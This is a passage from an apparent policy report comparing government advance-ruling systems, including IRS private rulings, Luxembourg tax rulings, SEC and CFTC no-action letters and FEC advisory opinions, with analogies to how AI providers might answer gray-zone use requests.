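Before the reforms of the 1970s, the IRS published fewer than 3% of its rulings. The rest went only to the taxpayers concerned, but tax lawyers soon found other people's rulings useful. Large firms collected rulings from their own clients' requests, and lawyers traded copies with colleagues at other firms who had some to offer in return. A lawyer with nothing to trade was unlikely to see any. Lederman cites a 1972 article whose author contacted tax practitioners and found that virtually all of them knew of cases in which a taxpayer had gained an advantage from a private ruling, or from learning of one that competitors had missed. These practitioners presumably dealt with rulings often, so their answers show that the advantage was real but not how common it was.

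The IRS had the largest collection of private rulings. A witness at a 1953 congressional hearing said that arguing with an agent who relied on a ruling the taxpayer could not see was "a sort of fighting-in-the-dark situation". By then the IRS was trying to end this practice, and its official position was that employees would not rely on unpublished rulings as precedent. Yet it kept an indexed "precedent" file of rulings it expected to need again. In 1967 employees went through more than 2,000 feet of shelves and re-stamped the files "reference". This is an especially clear case of informal precedent, because staff could still consult the same files.

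Secrecy also made favoritism easier. In 1953 a report to the House Ways and Means Committee described six cases in which senior Treasury officials had intervened for a taxpayer, at a cost of more than $10 million in revenue. Four of the cases involved rulings. In one, the chemical company Monsanto obtained a ruling after the IRS had turned down a New Hampshire electric utility on similar facts. Congressman Robert Kean, who wrote the report, thought publication might have deterred the officials, because the utility would have protested.

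Lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act finally forced the IRS to publish its rulings. The publisher Tax Analysts and Advocates and the Fruehauf Corporation each sued for copies, and the IRS argued that rulings were confidential, like tax returns. Two federal appeals courts disagreed. Congress responded in 1976 with section 6110 of the tax code, which requires the IRS to release rulings after removing names, other identifying details and trade secrets.

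The same section bars anyone from using or citing a ruling as precedent. Congressional staff explained at the time that the IRS would have to review each ruling much more thoroughly if rulings had precedential value. The ban therefore let the IRS keep issuing rulings at roughly the old speed. Any body that plans to answer individual AI requests faces the same choice, because answers that bind it in later cases need more careful checking.

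Lederman finds no sign that publication reduced requests for rulings, as opponents had warned it would. The number of rulings rose from 3,287 in 1977 to 5,782 in 1981. Publication plainly didn't end the program, but comparing totals from before and after it is less conclusive. The IRS closed 26,080 requests in 1976, when rulings were still secret, and 34,399 in 1983, but more than 16,000 of the 1976 requests concerned routine accounting changes. The total could have grown even if some taxpayers with sensitive plans had stopped asking.

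Published rulings need upkeep. A 2010 review by Australia's Inspector-General of Taxation reported that the country's public register held 80,000 edited rulings, some of them clearly wrong or out of date. Redaction is also harder in small business communities, where a few details can identify a taxpayer. Only three carmakers operate in Kentucky, so a ruling about "an automaker" would reveal much about the taxpayer's identity. The state's tax department adjusts such rulings case by case and lets the taxpayer check the text before release. Lederman suggests it could also delete the name of the industry.

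### How advisers use rulings they may not cite

Despite the ban, lawyers search the Lexis and Westlaw databases for private rulings, and courts often cite them as evidence of what the IRS believed the law to be. The Supreme Court had already done so in *Hanover Bank v. Commissioner* (1962). It said that the bank had no right to rely on private rulings addressed to others, but quoted one to support the bank's reading of the law. The IRS had revoked those rulings by then. Some courts still refuse to consider private rulings for any purpose.

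Advisers rarely need a court to accept a ruling. If the IRS has approved five similar transactions on similar terms, a client can copy those terms and be fairly confident that an examiner won't object. Lederman notes that a series of rulings can also show how the agency's view is changing before it publishes general guidance. IRS examiners consult rulings too. A 1984 article quoted an internal manual that told examiners not to treat rulings as precedents but encouraged them to use rulings "as a guide" along with other research.

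Copying is risky, though, because the redacted text may omit a fact that mattered to the decision, and the copier has no protection if the IRS changes its position. Anyone who wants that protection has to pay for a separate ruling.

### When a competitor gets a better answer

In the early 1950s, IBM and Remington Rand were the only makers of large electronic computers in the United States, and both paid a 10% excise tax on business machines. According to the Court of Claims in *International Business Machines Corporation v. the United States* (1965), Remington asked the IRS on April 13, 1955, to rule that certain of its computers were exempt, and the IRS agreed two days later in a short telegram.

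IBM heard about the telegram from its customers. In July it requested the same ruling for a computer identical in all significant respects, in a letter headed "Urgent! Please Expedite". The IRS didn't reply for more than two years. It then told IBM that the machines were taxable and always had been. It told Remington that its machines were taxable too, but only from February 1958. Remington also received a refund of more than $86,000 for taxes it had paid before the telegram.

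The sums involved may explain the delay. Both companies' claims raised the same legal question, but Remington sought a refund of $300,000, while IBM's first claim was for $5.8 million, nearly 20 times as much.

IBM sued for about $13.3 million. It conceded that its computers were business machines under the law, so its whole case was that the IRS had treated its rival, Remington, better. The government replied that each taxpayer must be judged on its own position, and that a mistake in Remington's favor gave IBM no rights. The court ruled for IBM. The law lets the IRS choose whether a ruling applies to the past, and the court held that the IRS had abused this discretion by taxing one competitor for years in which it had exempted the other. The judge wrote that equality of treatment is "so dominant in our understanding of justice" that officials with discretion must pay it the strictest attention.

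The decision suggested that the IRS owes a duty of consistency to taxpayers in similar positions. Givati relies on that duty to explain why rulings have precedential effects, but the duty is weaker than the decision implies. Lederman reports that later courts confined the case to its unusual facts, and that taxpayers who invoke the duty generally lose. In 2012 the IRS announced that it would no longer follow the decision, according to The Tax Adviser (2012), a professional magazine. IBM had also applied for its own ruling, so the case does little to help a competitor who never applied for one. But Givati's argument doesn't depend entirely on the law, because officials who know that a rival will complain have a reason to be careful with a generous ruling even if the rival would lose in court.

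A rival can only complain about a ruling it knows about, and the IRS still keeps one important kind, the advance pricing agreement, secret. In these agreements, a multinational company and one or more tax authorities settle in advance how the company will price sales between its own subsidiaries, which determines how much profit each country can tax. The IRS conceded in a 1990s lawsuit that the agreements were rulings it had to publish. Some companies took their concerns to Congress, which made the agreements confidential in 1999. By then the major accounting and law firms were building private libraries of them, much as their predecessors had done with letter rulings.

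The drug company Glaxo believed this secrecy had hidden unequal treatment. SmithKline Beecham obtained an agreement for its ulcer drug Tagamet in 1993, but the IRS did not act on Glaxo's request for a similar one for Zantac. The economist who prepared the pricing studies for both drugs considered the cases closely comparable, but was hardly neutral, having worked for the applicants. The two companies later merged, and the combined firm settled its pricing dispute with the IRS for $3.4 billion.

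### Luxembourg before the leak

In Luxembourg, an accounting or law firm typically drafted the ruling its client wanted and took it to Sociétés 6, the tax office that handled holding companies and financial firms. No statute set out the procedure. The tax scholar Omri Marian studied a sample of 172 leaked rulings and found that the office had approved about 40% of them on the day they arrived. Half of the 172 dealt with five or more issues. One business lawyer recalled that with a little luck, advisers could get "a good fifteen rulings in two hours".

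The rulings could be very generous. Luxembourg's corporate tax rate was about 29%, but some rulings set the company's taxable margin as low as 0.015625% of the money that passed through the country. On a loan of €1 billion, that margin would be €156,250 and the tax about €45,000.

Marian describes how a Luxembourg ruling could eliminate tax in other countries. An investor in one country finances a company in another through a Luxembourg subsidiary. Under the ruling, the company's payment counts as interest when it leaves, so the company deducts it from its taxable profit. When the same money reaches the investor, it counts as a dividend, which the investor's country doesn't tax. Neither country collects tax on the payment, and Luxembourg keeps a small amount. A Luxembourg tax lawyer told the *Wall Street Journal* that structures approved this way brought in up to 80% of the country's €1.5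 billion in annual corporate tax revenue.

Givati expects lost revenue to make a tax authority too strict. Luxembourg had the opposite incentive, because each approval attracted money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere and other countries bore most of the loss. An AI provider is in a similar position if it earns fees from approved users while other people suffer the harm from any misuse. Providers have more to fear from a visible disaster than Luxembourg did from another country's lost revenue, which should make them more careful.

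The leak is much better evidence of generosity than of inconsistency. Proving inconsistent treatment would require two similar companies with different answers, but the documents came mostly from successful requests by clients of one accounting firm, PwC. A former employee of PwC's Luxembourg office leaked the first batch, 548 documents concerning 340 multinationals. A second batch included work by the other three Big Four accounting firms and by several law firms. PwC evidently had a substantial private library of rulings, which would have taught its staff what the tax office accepted. However, there is no evidence that Luxembourg firms traded rulings with each other as American lawyers did.

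Unequal access is easier to show. Two Luxembourg lawyers wrote that individuals and companies assigned to other tax offices may have found it harder to get a ruling, and that this raised a question under the constitution's guarantee of equality before the tax law. In December 2014 the finance ministry denied that the big firms had enjoyed any privilege and said that every taxpayer could apply on an equal basis. Both accounts may be correct, because the right to apply is of little use to taxpayers who don't know the procedure exists, and in a secret system those who do know are mostly clients of large firms.

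### What changed after 2014

Luxembourg wrote its procedure into law from January 2015 and began charging €3,000 to €10,000 per request. In 2019 it received less than 3% of the number of requests for advance pricing agreements that it had received in 2014. It granted 117 such agreements within the EU in 2013 and three in 2019.

Too much changed at once to conclude that exposure frightened companies away. The official who had run Sociétés 6 retired in 2013, the new process was slower, the office rejected a larger share of requests, and other governments began to receive information about the rulings. Lederman points out that the collapse also provides little evidence about American-style redacted publication, because Luxembourg never tried it and newspapers named the companies in the leak.

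The European Commission challenged individual rulings under the EU's ban on state aid, which forbids governments to favor particular companies in ways that distort competition and trade between member states. In 2015 it decided that Luxembourg had given Fiat an illegal advantage and the Netherlands had done the same for Starbucks. It later reached a similar decision about Ireland and Apple. The EU's General Court annulled the Starbucks decision in 2019, and the Court of Justice annulled the Fiat decision in 2022 because the Commission had not measured the ruling against Luxembourg's own tax law. But in 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Apple decision, and Ireland had to collect about €13 billion from the company.

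Apple had followed rulings that the Irish tax authority never repudiated, but those rulings did not protect the company from a different authority applying different law, even decades after the first one.

State-aid cases take years, so the EU also made governments tell each other about their rulings. Since 2017 each member state has had to send the others details of its new cross-border rulings every six months, including company names and the sums involved. The other states can ask for the full text. The member states limited the Commission to basic information without company names, which it can use only to check that the exchange is working. Some scholars read this restriction as an attempt to prevent more state-aid cases.

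The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, set up a wider exchange that includes the United States but has larger gaps. Governments don't have to report the sums involved on the standard form, and the rules don't cover pricing agreements that two or more governments have signed. Of the 124 pricing agreements the IRS concluded in 2021, 99 were of this kind.

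These exchanges help a government that is losing tax revenue find out why, but they don't help a competitor who wants the same treatment or a small firm trying to learn what the authority accepts. Lederman therefore recommends publishing redacted rulings as well, including pricing agreements as far as possible.

Companies may also have found a way around the new rules. In 2021 a group of European newspapers reported that advisers in Luxembourg had been sending the tax office "information letters" since about 2015. According to the reports, an adviser described a planned structure in a letter, and officials signaled informally whether they would accept it. Luxembourg's government denied that its officials gave any such confirmation. The EU's rules cover advance rulings in any form, binding or not, so an approval of this sort would have to go into the exchange, but an unwritten one leaves no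 document to send.

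## No-action letters from the US securities and commodities regulators

The IRS generally has to honor a private letter ruling, but a no-action letter from SEC staff gives its holder almost no legal protection. Companies rely on no-action letters anyway, and their lawyers read letters issued to others as a guide to the law. In November 2025 SEC staff largely stopped answering one large category of requests, which has provided some evidence of what people do when advance rulings disappear.

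### Weak protection, strong reliance

A company that wants a no-action letter describes its plan and argues that the plan is lawful. According to the SEC's account, quoted in Steel's *The Underground Rulification of the Ordinary Business Operations Exclusion*, staff writing a full reply describe the request, analyze the facts, discuss the relevant rules and, if they agree, state that they would not recommend enforcement. Many replies are much less detailed. Letters about shareholder proposals often run to two paragraphs, with hardly any reasoning.

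As at the CFTC, the SEC staff's promise doesn't bind the commissioners or stop anyone else from suing. A court probably wouldn't hold the SEC to it either. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* draws on interviews with 135 people and concludes that at the SEC "official legal reliability is weak, but de facto reliability is strong". *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a student article that quotes this finding, adds that agencies usually honor their letters and rarely withdraw them.

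The most likely reason is that the staff who make the promise control whether it is kept. In Parrillo's account, staff promise not to bring the transaction to the commission's attention, and the commission is unlikely to pursue one its staff never raise. Staff also deal with the same law firms year after year, and one broken promise would make every later letter worth less. Interviews are good evidence that people trust the letters, but they can't show how often staff have betrayed that trust.

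An AI provider could offer similar practical protection without a binding contract, but only if the people who answer requests can also stop the requester's account from being closed over the use in question. Otherwise, an automated system could ban a researcher the week after the policy team sends a favorable letter.

### How letters turn into rules

The best-documented letters concern shareholder proposals. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who meets certain conditions can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The company must print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document that lets shareholders vote without attending, but can leave it out on any of thirteen substantive grounds, such as that it concerns the company's "ordinary business operations". A company that plans to do so must send its reasons to the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before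 it files the proxy statement. Until late 2025, nearly every company that sent its reasons also asked for a no-action letter, and the shareholder could argue against the request.

In 1991 the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel adopted a policy against employing gay people, and managers began firing staff. Shareholders proposed a ban on such discrimination. In a no-action letter, SEC staff let the company exclude the proposal and said they would treat proposals about any public company's general workforce as ordinary business, even if they raised a social issue. Courts held that the letter was not binding, but Steel reports that it had far-reaching practical effects. The SEC reversed the policy in 1998, after asking for public comment, and told staff to judge such proposals case by case.

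Steel then examined 250 letters to Fortune 500 companies from the 2015 season and found that staff had drifted back toward fixed rules. When staff gave an opinion on the ordinary-business ground, they put 86% of the proposals into a named category, such as "employee policy". The category perfectly predicted whether they would allow exclusion. But staff chose the category in the same letter as the answer, so they may sometimes have chosen it to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

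The SEC encourages people to treat no-action letters as precedent. Its rule on shareholder proposals asks companies to cite earlier letters as authority where possible, and in 1976 it announced a monthly list of significant letters. Many securities lawyers use letters as "de facto law" when they advise clients. A shareholder may therefore be denied a vote on a proposal because someone else lost the same argument years earlier, in a letter such as Cracker Barrel.

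Courts differ on how much weight the letters deserve. Most treat them as persuasive only, so a judge follows a letter if its reasoning is good, but a two-paragraph letter contains little reasoning. Some judges have mistaken staff letters for the commission's official interpretations. In *Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart* (2015), a federal appeals court described the letters as informal and nonbinding but still based a fairly rigid test on a series of them. A concurring judge and the SEC's staff both preferred a more flexible approach.

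Staff can also abandon their own precedents. Skadden's *SEC Increases the Unpredictability of the Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* (2022) reported that staff reversed both recent and long-standing positions in the 2022 season, surprising even lawyers who had expected some uncertainty. The letters evidently bound companies and shareholders more than they bound the staff who wrote them.

### How often staff agree, and how consistently

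*Can Shareholder Proposals Hurt Shareholders?* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi, 2021) covers all 3,903 requests to exclude a shareholder proposal from 2007 to 2019. SEC staff granted 55% and declined 28%, and 14% were withdrawn before a decision. Excluding withdrawals, companies won about two-thirds of the time. An answer took 40 days on average, far less than most of the tax rulings in the Treasury audit.

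Consistency is harder to measure because two proposals are rarely identical. Burke (2023), in *SEC Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*, examined what predicted the outcome of 3,040 responses between 2008 and 2019. Legal factors, such as the ground for exclusion, accounted for about 76% of the variation that the analysis could explain, and the identity of the staff member who handled the request accounted for another 12%. This suggests that some companies would have received a different answer from a different staff member. The 12% is not the share of decisions that depended on the reviewer, however, because much of the variation remained unexplained and the SEC doesn't assign requests at random.

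Some factors that should have been irrelevant also mattered. Burke found that staff were 15% more likely to let companies exclude proposals from individuals than proposals from unions. Matsusaka and colleagues found that staff were about 20% more likely to allow exclusion of unpopular types of proposal, even after accounting for the rule the company invoked, although staff officially don't consider a proposal's merits. The same study found no robust difference between periods of Democratic and Republican control, though a conservative group later alleged bias in court.

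The sharpest contrast with tax rulings is the high uptake. Requesting a tax ruling invites scrutiny that the taxpayer might otherwise escape. A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder's proposal already had to report its plan to the SEC and the shareholder, so requesting a no-action letter brought hardly any extra scrutiny. Users of AI models don't have to declare gray-zone projects, but if they did, uptake of AI rulings would probably be high too.

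These letters are also easier to get right than most AI rulings would be. The shareholder has a strong incentive to point out false statements in the company's request, and a wrongly approved request usually means only that shareholders miss one vote. When a researcher asks a provider for help with an exploit, no opponent is there to challenge the researcher's claims.

### What happened when the answers stopped

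On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced they would stop answering most no-action requests about shareholder proposals for the 2025–2026 season. They cited a backlog after the government shutdown and the large body of existing guidance (SEC, 2025, reprinted by Mondo Visione). Companies still had to give notice when excluding a proposal. If a company declared without qualification that it had a "reasonable basis" for the exclusion, staff would reply that they did not object, based solely on that declaration. About 95% of notices included the declaration, according to *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (Gerber and Gim, 2026).

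The SEC had proposed giving up or shrinking this role in 1982 and 1997, but backed down both times after public opposition. This time it didn't ask for comments. Some observers expected companies to exclude almost anything they disliked, while others thought companies would become more careful without a letter to cite.

The figures below come from Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The firm files more than a fifth of all no-action requests on shareholder proposals, so it knows the process well but represents clients on one side of it. The 2024 total and exclusion share are calculated from the firm's other figures.

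| Season | Proposals submitted | Requests or notices to exclude | Withdrawn | Refused by staff | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 930 | 269 (29% of proposals) | 57 | 66 | 142 (about 15%) |
| 2025 | 802 | 378 (47%) | 75 | 89 | 201 (25%) |
| 2026 | 640 | 179 (28%) | 13 | 0 | 166 (26%) |

Companies seem more cautious than in 2025. They tried to exclude less than half as many proposals, and the share they excluded barely changed. Other counts also show a decline, though its size varies. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) counted a fall from 355 requests to 227, and from 192 exclusions to 174. Companies probably used to send in weak arguments on the chance that one would work, because they risked little when staff could simply refuse a request. After November 2025, a weak argument might lead to a lawsuit instead.

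But 2025 was an unusual year. ISS-Corporate's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) notes that SEC staff issued a bulletin in February 2025 that made exclusion easier. One shareholder, Chris Mueller, also attracted 44 exclusion notices that year by repeatedly failing to prove eligibility, then submitted nothing in 2026. Even with all 44 removed from the 2025 count, requests fell by about 46%, so Mueller explains only a little of the drop, and the bulletin may explain much more.

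Companies don't look cautious compared with 2024. They challenged about the same share of proposals in both years but excluded about 26% in 2026, up from about 15% in 2024, because nobody turned them down and few requests ended in withdrawal. If staff had refused the 166 requests at the 2025 rate of 31%, about 50 more proposals would have stayed on the ballot. That is probably an overestimate, since companies may have submitted only their stronger cases. The bulletin also remained in force, so some of the increase since 2024 would have happened even if staff had still been answering requests.

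The end of staff review hurt some shareholders much more than others. By Gerber and Gim's count, nearly half of the excluded proposals came from the veteran activist John Chevedden. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, found in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) that the share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half.

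The threat of a lawsuit is the obvious explanation. Six companies faced suits over exclusions in 2026, but Steel found only one suit from the 2015 season, when staff made more than 200 decisions. Three of the six companies settled. Courts refused to order UnitedHealth and the insurer Chubb to print the proposals they had excluded, but New York State's pension fund won an injunction against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. The fund management firm Trillium got a different proposal onto BJ's ballot without suing, by threatening to campaign for several proposals at once. Lawsuits and campaigns both take money, and five of the six plaintiffs were institutions. The sixth was an individual associated with the animal rights group PETA.

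Staff had therefore been providing a cheap substitute for litigation. An independent AI researcher is in much the same position as an individual shareholder. If a provider stopped answering questions about gray-zone uses, large security firms could still negotiate with it or switch to another provider, but the people with the least to offer it would have to guess which uses it allowed.

Toniolo (2026), in *The Impact of SEC Punting*, compared how each company in the S&P 1500 handled shareholder proposals in 2025 and 2026. The number of proposals that reached a ballot fell by 10%, from 423 to 382. Exclusions on the ground that a proposal was false or misleading, which is a matter of judgment, rose nearly fivefold. The chipmaker Skyworks excluded a proposal to end supermajority voting, although 98.8% of shareholders had supported the same text in a vote a year earlier. Companies more than doubled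 the rate at which they excluded proposals for an independent board chair from established individual filers, but they excluded none of the similar proposals from opponents of environmental and social initiatives.

Toniolo also found signs of a chilling effect. Shareholders submitted 15% fewer proposals, down from 619 to 526, and the entire fall in ballot items came from environmental and social topics. Some interviewees said less established filers had been deterred. This evidence is weak, however. By Gibson Dunn's count, climate proposals had already dropped from 126 in 2024 to 80 in 2025, before reaching 37 in 2026. Glass Lewis attributes the overall decline mostly to older trends, including pushback against such proposals and the success of earlier ones.

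Toniolo's comparison assumes that nothing else important changed between the two seasons. But shareholders usually submit proposals in the last months of one year and the first weeks of the next, so most of the 2025 proposals were probably submitted before the February bulletin. The 2026 season was the first in which shareholders could take the bulletin into account when deciding what to submit, and some may have given up because of it rather than because staff had stopped answering.

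The experiment is unlikely to produce cleaner evidence in a second year. On August 14, 2026, the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended all replies on shareholder proposals, including the automatic ones. In September the commission went further, proposing in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) to leave the whole matter to state law and company documents. The commission had not held a final vote by December 1, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), which argues against the plan. Two investor groups are also suing the SEC over the November policy, which they say was a new rule that required public comment.

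### PredictIt and the withdrawn letter

In 2014 staff at the CFTC gave a no-action letter to PredictIt, a market where people trade contracts on political events such as elections. The letter set nine conditions. PredictIt had to stay small and not-for-profit, serve only academic and research purposes, and be controlled by university faculty. The letter also limited each contract to 5,000 traders and capped how much each trader could invest. The remaining conditions covered the types of contract, brokerage, checks on users, fees and advertising.

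These conditions limited the damage if staff had misjudged the project. A provider could similarly limit the damage from a gray-zone use by capping the number of devices a researcher may test, or by banning tests on devices in use. But some of PredictIt's conditions were much easier to check than others. Anyone with the data could check the limit of 5,000, but people could disagree about what counted as "small".

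PredictIt operated under the letter for eight years. In August 2022, CFTC staff withdrew it, saying that PredictIt had not followed the letter's terms, but they did not specify which ones. They told the market to close all remaining positions by February 15, 2023. PredictIt's affiliates sued in September 2022. As the deadline approached, the trial court had not ruled on their request for an injunction, so they appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit.

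US courts can usually review an agency's action only if it is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. No-action letters had never met this test, because they bind nobody. In July 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that the withdrawal of PredictIt's letter did meet it, because PredictIt could not appeal within the agency and losing the letter exposed it to enforcement. Carlton Fields' *Fifth Circuit Breaks From No-Action Pack* explains that the court also treated the letter as something like a license, since it let PredictIt operate without meeting the usual requirements. Federal law restricts how an agency can take a license away.

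The majority gave weight to reliance, writing that a business asks for a letter to get a "green light before plunging significant resources" into a project, as Courthouse News quotes the opinion. A letter that staff can withdraw without giving a reason is worth much less to anyone deciding whether to invest. The court concluded that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary because staff had not explained it. Staff had sent a new letter in March 2023 with some explanation and a chance to respond, but the court held that reasons given after the decision could not justify it.

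PredictIt won an injunction. The order, as quoted by the law firm Willkie, barred the CFTC from closing the market until 60 days after a final judgment, so the February 2023 deadline lapsed. Staff could still try again to withdraw the letter, with proper reasons and a fair procedure, because the court never held that it had to stay in place forever.

Judge James Ho, who agreed with the result, pointed out that no other federal appeals court had treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as final, and that some had held the opposite. A third judge dissented. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* argues that the majority was wrong because a no-action letter resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which courts normally do not review. If letters are hard to withdraw, staff may issue fewer of them or attach more conditions. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt’s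 legal struggle could hamper regulators* warns that the decision could affect other agencies, including the consumer finance bureau, which has used such letters for AI lending.

The worry seems overstated if an agency only has to explain itself. Giving reasons for a withdrawal takes far less work than defending a lawsuit, and *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* itself describes withdrawals as rare. The Fifth Circuit also kept its ruling within limits when it refused, in a later case about the supermarket company Kroger, to review the SEC staff's position on a shareholder proposal. One reason, according to Proskauer's *On Procedural Grounds, the 5th Circuit Rules in SEC’s Favor*, was that nobody had completed an appeal to the full commission. The two decisions are compatible if review depends on whether the agency offers its own appeal, which PredictIt did not have.

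None of this law applies to AI providers, which are private companies and can write their own terms for withdrawing access. A researcher who has spent months on a project would still want to know which condition they had supposedly broken and have a chance to respond before the deadline, neither of which PredictIt got in August 2022.

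## Advisory opinions on elections, health care and foreign bribery

A no-action letter offers little protection beyond the staff's word. Congress gave three other kinds of US advance ruling definite but different legal effects. An opinion from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) protects anyone whose activity matches the one it describes. An opinion from the health department's inspector general on kickbacks protects only the people who requested it. A Justice Department opinion on foreign bribery gives the requester a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so a court assumes the conduct was lawful unless the government shows otherwise.

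### What each procedure offers

The FEC regulates money in federal campaigns. It has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to issue an opinion. According to the FEC's *The advisory opinion process*, anyone may ask about their own current or planned activity if they describe all the relevant facts. Staff have ten days to decide whether the request is complete. They then publish it and take public comments for ten days. The commission publishes its draft answers and usually votes in an open meeting, where the requester can answer questions.

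The health opinions mostly concern the federal anti-kickback law, which bans payments for referring patients whose care a federal program covers. The ban is so broad that it can apply to harmless arrangements. A requester must be a party to the arrangement, which must either already exist or be planned in good faith. The plan can depend on getting a favorable answer, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The requester pays for preparing the opinion. If the cost is about to exceed an agreed amount, the office stops counting time toward its deadline until the requester tells it to continue.

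The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bans bribing foreign officials to win business. A company covered by the act can ask the Justice Department for an opinion on a real transaction, but only on the parts that haven't happened yet. A senior officer must sign the request. If the department approves the conduct, it is presumed to comply with the act. Prosecutors who later challenge it must rebut that presumption by a preponderance of the evidence, and the court considers whether the company told the department everything.

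| | Elections | Health care | Foreign bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 52 U.S.C. § 30108 | Social Security Act, section 1128D(b) | Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and 28 CFR Part 80 |
| Who may ask | Anyone, about their own activity | A party to the arrangement | A US business or US-listed company that is a party to the deal |
| Deadline | 60 days, or 20 for a candidate close to an election | 60 days from formal acceptance | 30 days from a complete request |
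| Hypothetical questions | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Effect of a favorable answer | No sanction for good-faith reliance | Binds the health department | Rebuttable presumption of compliance |
| Who can rely on it | Anyone whose activity is the same in all material aspects | Requesters only | Companies that joined the request |
| Fee | None | The cost of the work | None |
| What the public sees | The named request, comments, drafts and the opinion | A redacted opinion | A summary, usually without the company's name |

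Election opinions once worked much like the bribery ones. Under the 1974 law, only officeholders, candidates and political committees could request an opinion, and the law presumed that a requester who followed it in good faith was complying. In 1976 Congress replaced that presumption with immunity from sanctions and extended the protection to anyone in a materially indistinguishable position, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. In 1980 Congress let any person request an opinion and replaced the vague duty to answer within a "reasonable time" with the 60-day limit.

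The stronger protection came with a limit. The FEC can't use an advisory opinion to announce a new rule of law, which has to begin as a regulation. An opinion can only apply existing rules to a particular set of facts, although anyone else with the same facts can then rely on it.

### Why so few companies ask about bribery

The Center for Public Integrity, a news organization, reported in 2014 that the FEC had averaged about 36 requests a year over the previous three decades. The health inspector general has issued roughly 15 opinions a year since the program began in 1997. The Justice Department has issued a little over 60 since 1980, or fewer than two a year, and none between November 2014 and August 2020.

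Fees and deadlines don't explain this ranking, because the bribery opinions are free and have the shortest deadline, 30 days. That period starts only when the department has all the information it wants, so an answer can take much longer, but the health office's period also starts late. Publication doesn't explain the ranking either, because the FEC gets the most requests even though it puts the requester's name and plan online before it answers.

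Fear of exposure is a better explanation if it means exposure to an enforcer rather than to the public. A company that asks about a payment to a foreign official must describe the payment to the department that would prosecute it. The department may keep the documents and use them for other government purposes even if the company withdraws the request. In return, the company gets only a presumption. Political committees must already file regular public reports of what they raise and spend, so a request gives the FEC less new information. Companies that wanted to exclude shareholder proposals were in a similar position, and nearly all asked for a letter.

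The numbers can't prove this because, as with tax rulings, nobody counts the people who could have asked. They do show that a fast, free procedure can attract almost nobody. An AI provider that sends requests straight to the team that closes accounts might also receive almost none.

Requests to the FEC have declined too, to 19 in 2013. The Center for Public Integrity suggested four reasons. Commissioners deadlocked more often, so a requester might get no answer. Even a unanimous answer could be incomplete. In 2014 all six commissioners agreed that a committee could accept up to $100 in Bitcoin from each contributor, but they didn't address larger amounts. The FEC was also imposing fewer penalties, which made it safer to go ahead without asking. Finally, a requester who got an unfavorable answer might have been better off not asking.

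Deadlock can't fully explain the low number of requests. From 2000 to 2005 the commission deadlocked on only one of 170 requests, yet it handled only about 28 a year, well below the long-run average. The lowest annual total up to 2014 was 15, in 2002, when requesters could be almost certain of an answer. Weak enforcement is a more general explanation and the one the decision model predicts, but the Center's figures don't allow a proper test of it.

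### How one group's opinion became everyone's

In January 2024 Texas Majority PAC, which works to elect Democrats in Texas, asked the FEC whether its payments for door-to-door canvassing would count as contributions to federal candidates and their parties. The PAC wanted to pay for scripts and leaflets that mentioned the candidates, and to consult the candidates and parties about the work.

A great deal of money depended on the answer. An individual may currently give a federal candidate no more than $3,500 per election, and corporations and unions may not give anything. The law generally treats spending that a group coordinates with a candidate as a contribution, because the group could otherwise evade these limits by paying the candidate's bills.

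The FEC's special regulation for coordinated communications covers only certain media, such as broadcasts, newspapers, mass mailings and phone banks. The nonprofit Campaign Legal Center argued that a general regulation on coordination covers everything else, including canvassing. On March 20, 2024, the commission decided 4–2 that the Texas group's payments would not be coordinated expenditures, with all three Republicans and one Democrat in favor.

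In a court filing, the Republican National Committee (2026) said that it had worked with outside groups on canvassing during the 2024 elections in line with the opinion, and that it was still relying on it. It called this reliance a "legal right", a phrase from a 2010 appeals court decision. The committee has an obvious interest in a broad reading, but its opponent, the Campaign Legal Center, also says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that such opinions bind the commission and protect anyone whose activity is materially indistinguishable. The two sides disagree about whether this opinion was lawful.

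The word "indistinguishable" is hard to apply. The Texas group mainly wanted to win state elections. A group that works with a national party and canvasses mainly for a congressional candidate is doing something similar, but a critic could argue that the difference is material. Those who copy the activity can judge the similarity themselves without advance approval, but they lose their protection if the commission or a court later disagrees. The requester runs a smaller risk because the opinion describes the requester's own facts. A similarity test for AI requests would leave copiers with the same problem.

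Givati expects copying to make a ruling body stricter, but the Texas vote suggests that it can also make one more lenient. Three Republican commissioners gave a Democratic group a permission that their own party could use immediately. They may have thought the law required it, and two Democrats voted against the ruling even though it would help their side too. Still, commissioners have less reason to fear copying when the copiers include people they want to help.

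Formal precedent is hard to undo. The Campaign Legal Center had urged the FEC to reject the request, but it didn't sue until May 2026, after both parties had organized around the opinion. Only a commissioner who voted for an opinion can move to reconsider it, and four commissioners must agree. Of the four who voted for the Texas opinion, only one was still in office when the center sued. If the court sets the opinion aside, the statute would presumably still protect people who had already relied on it in good faith, but they would have to change their plans for the next election.

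### Deadlock and the missing quorum

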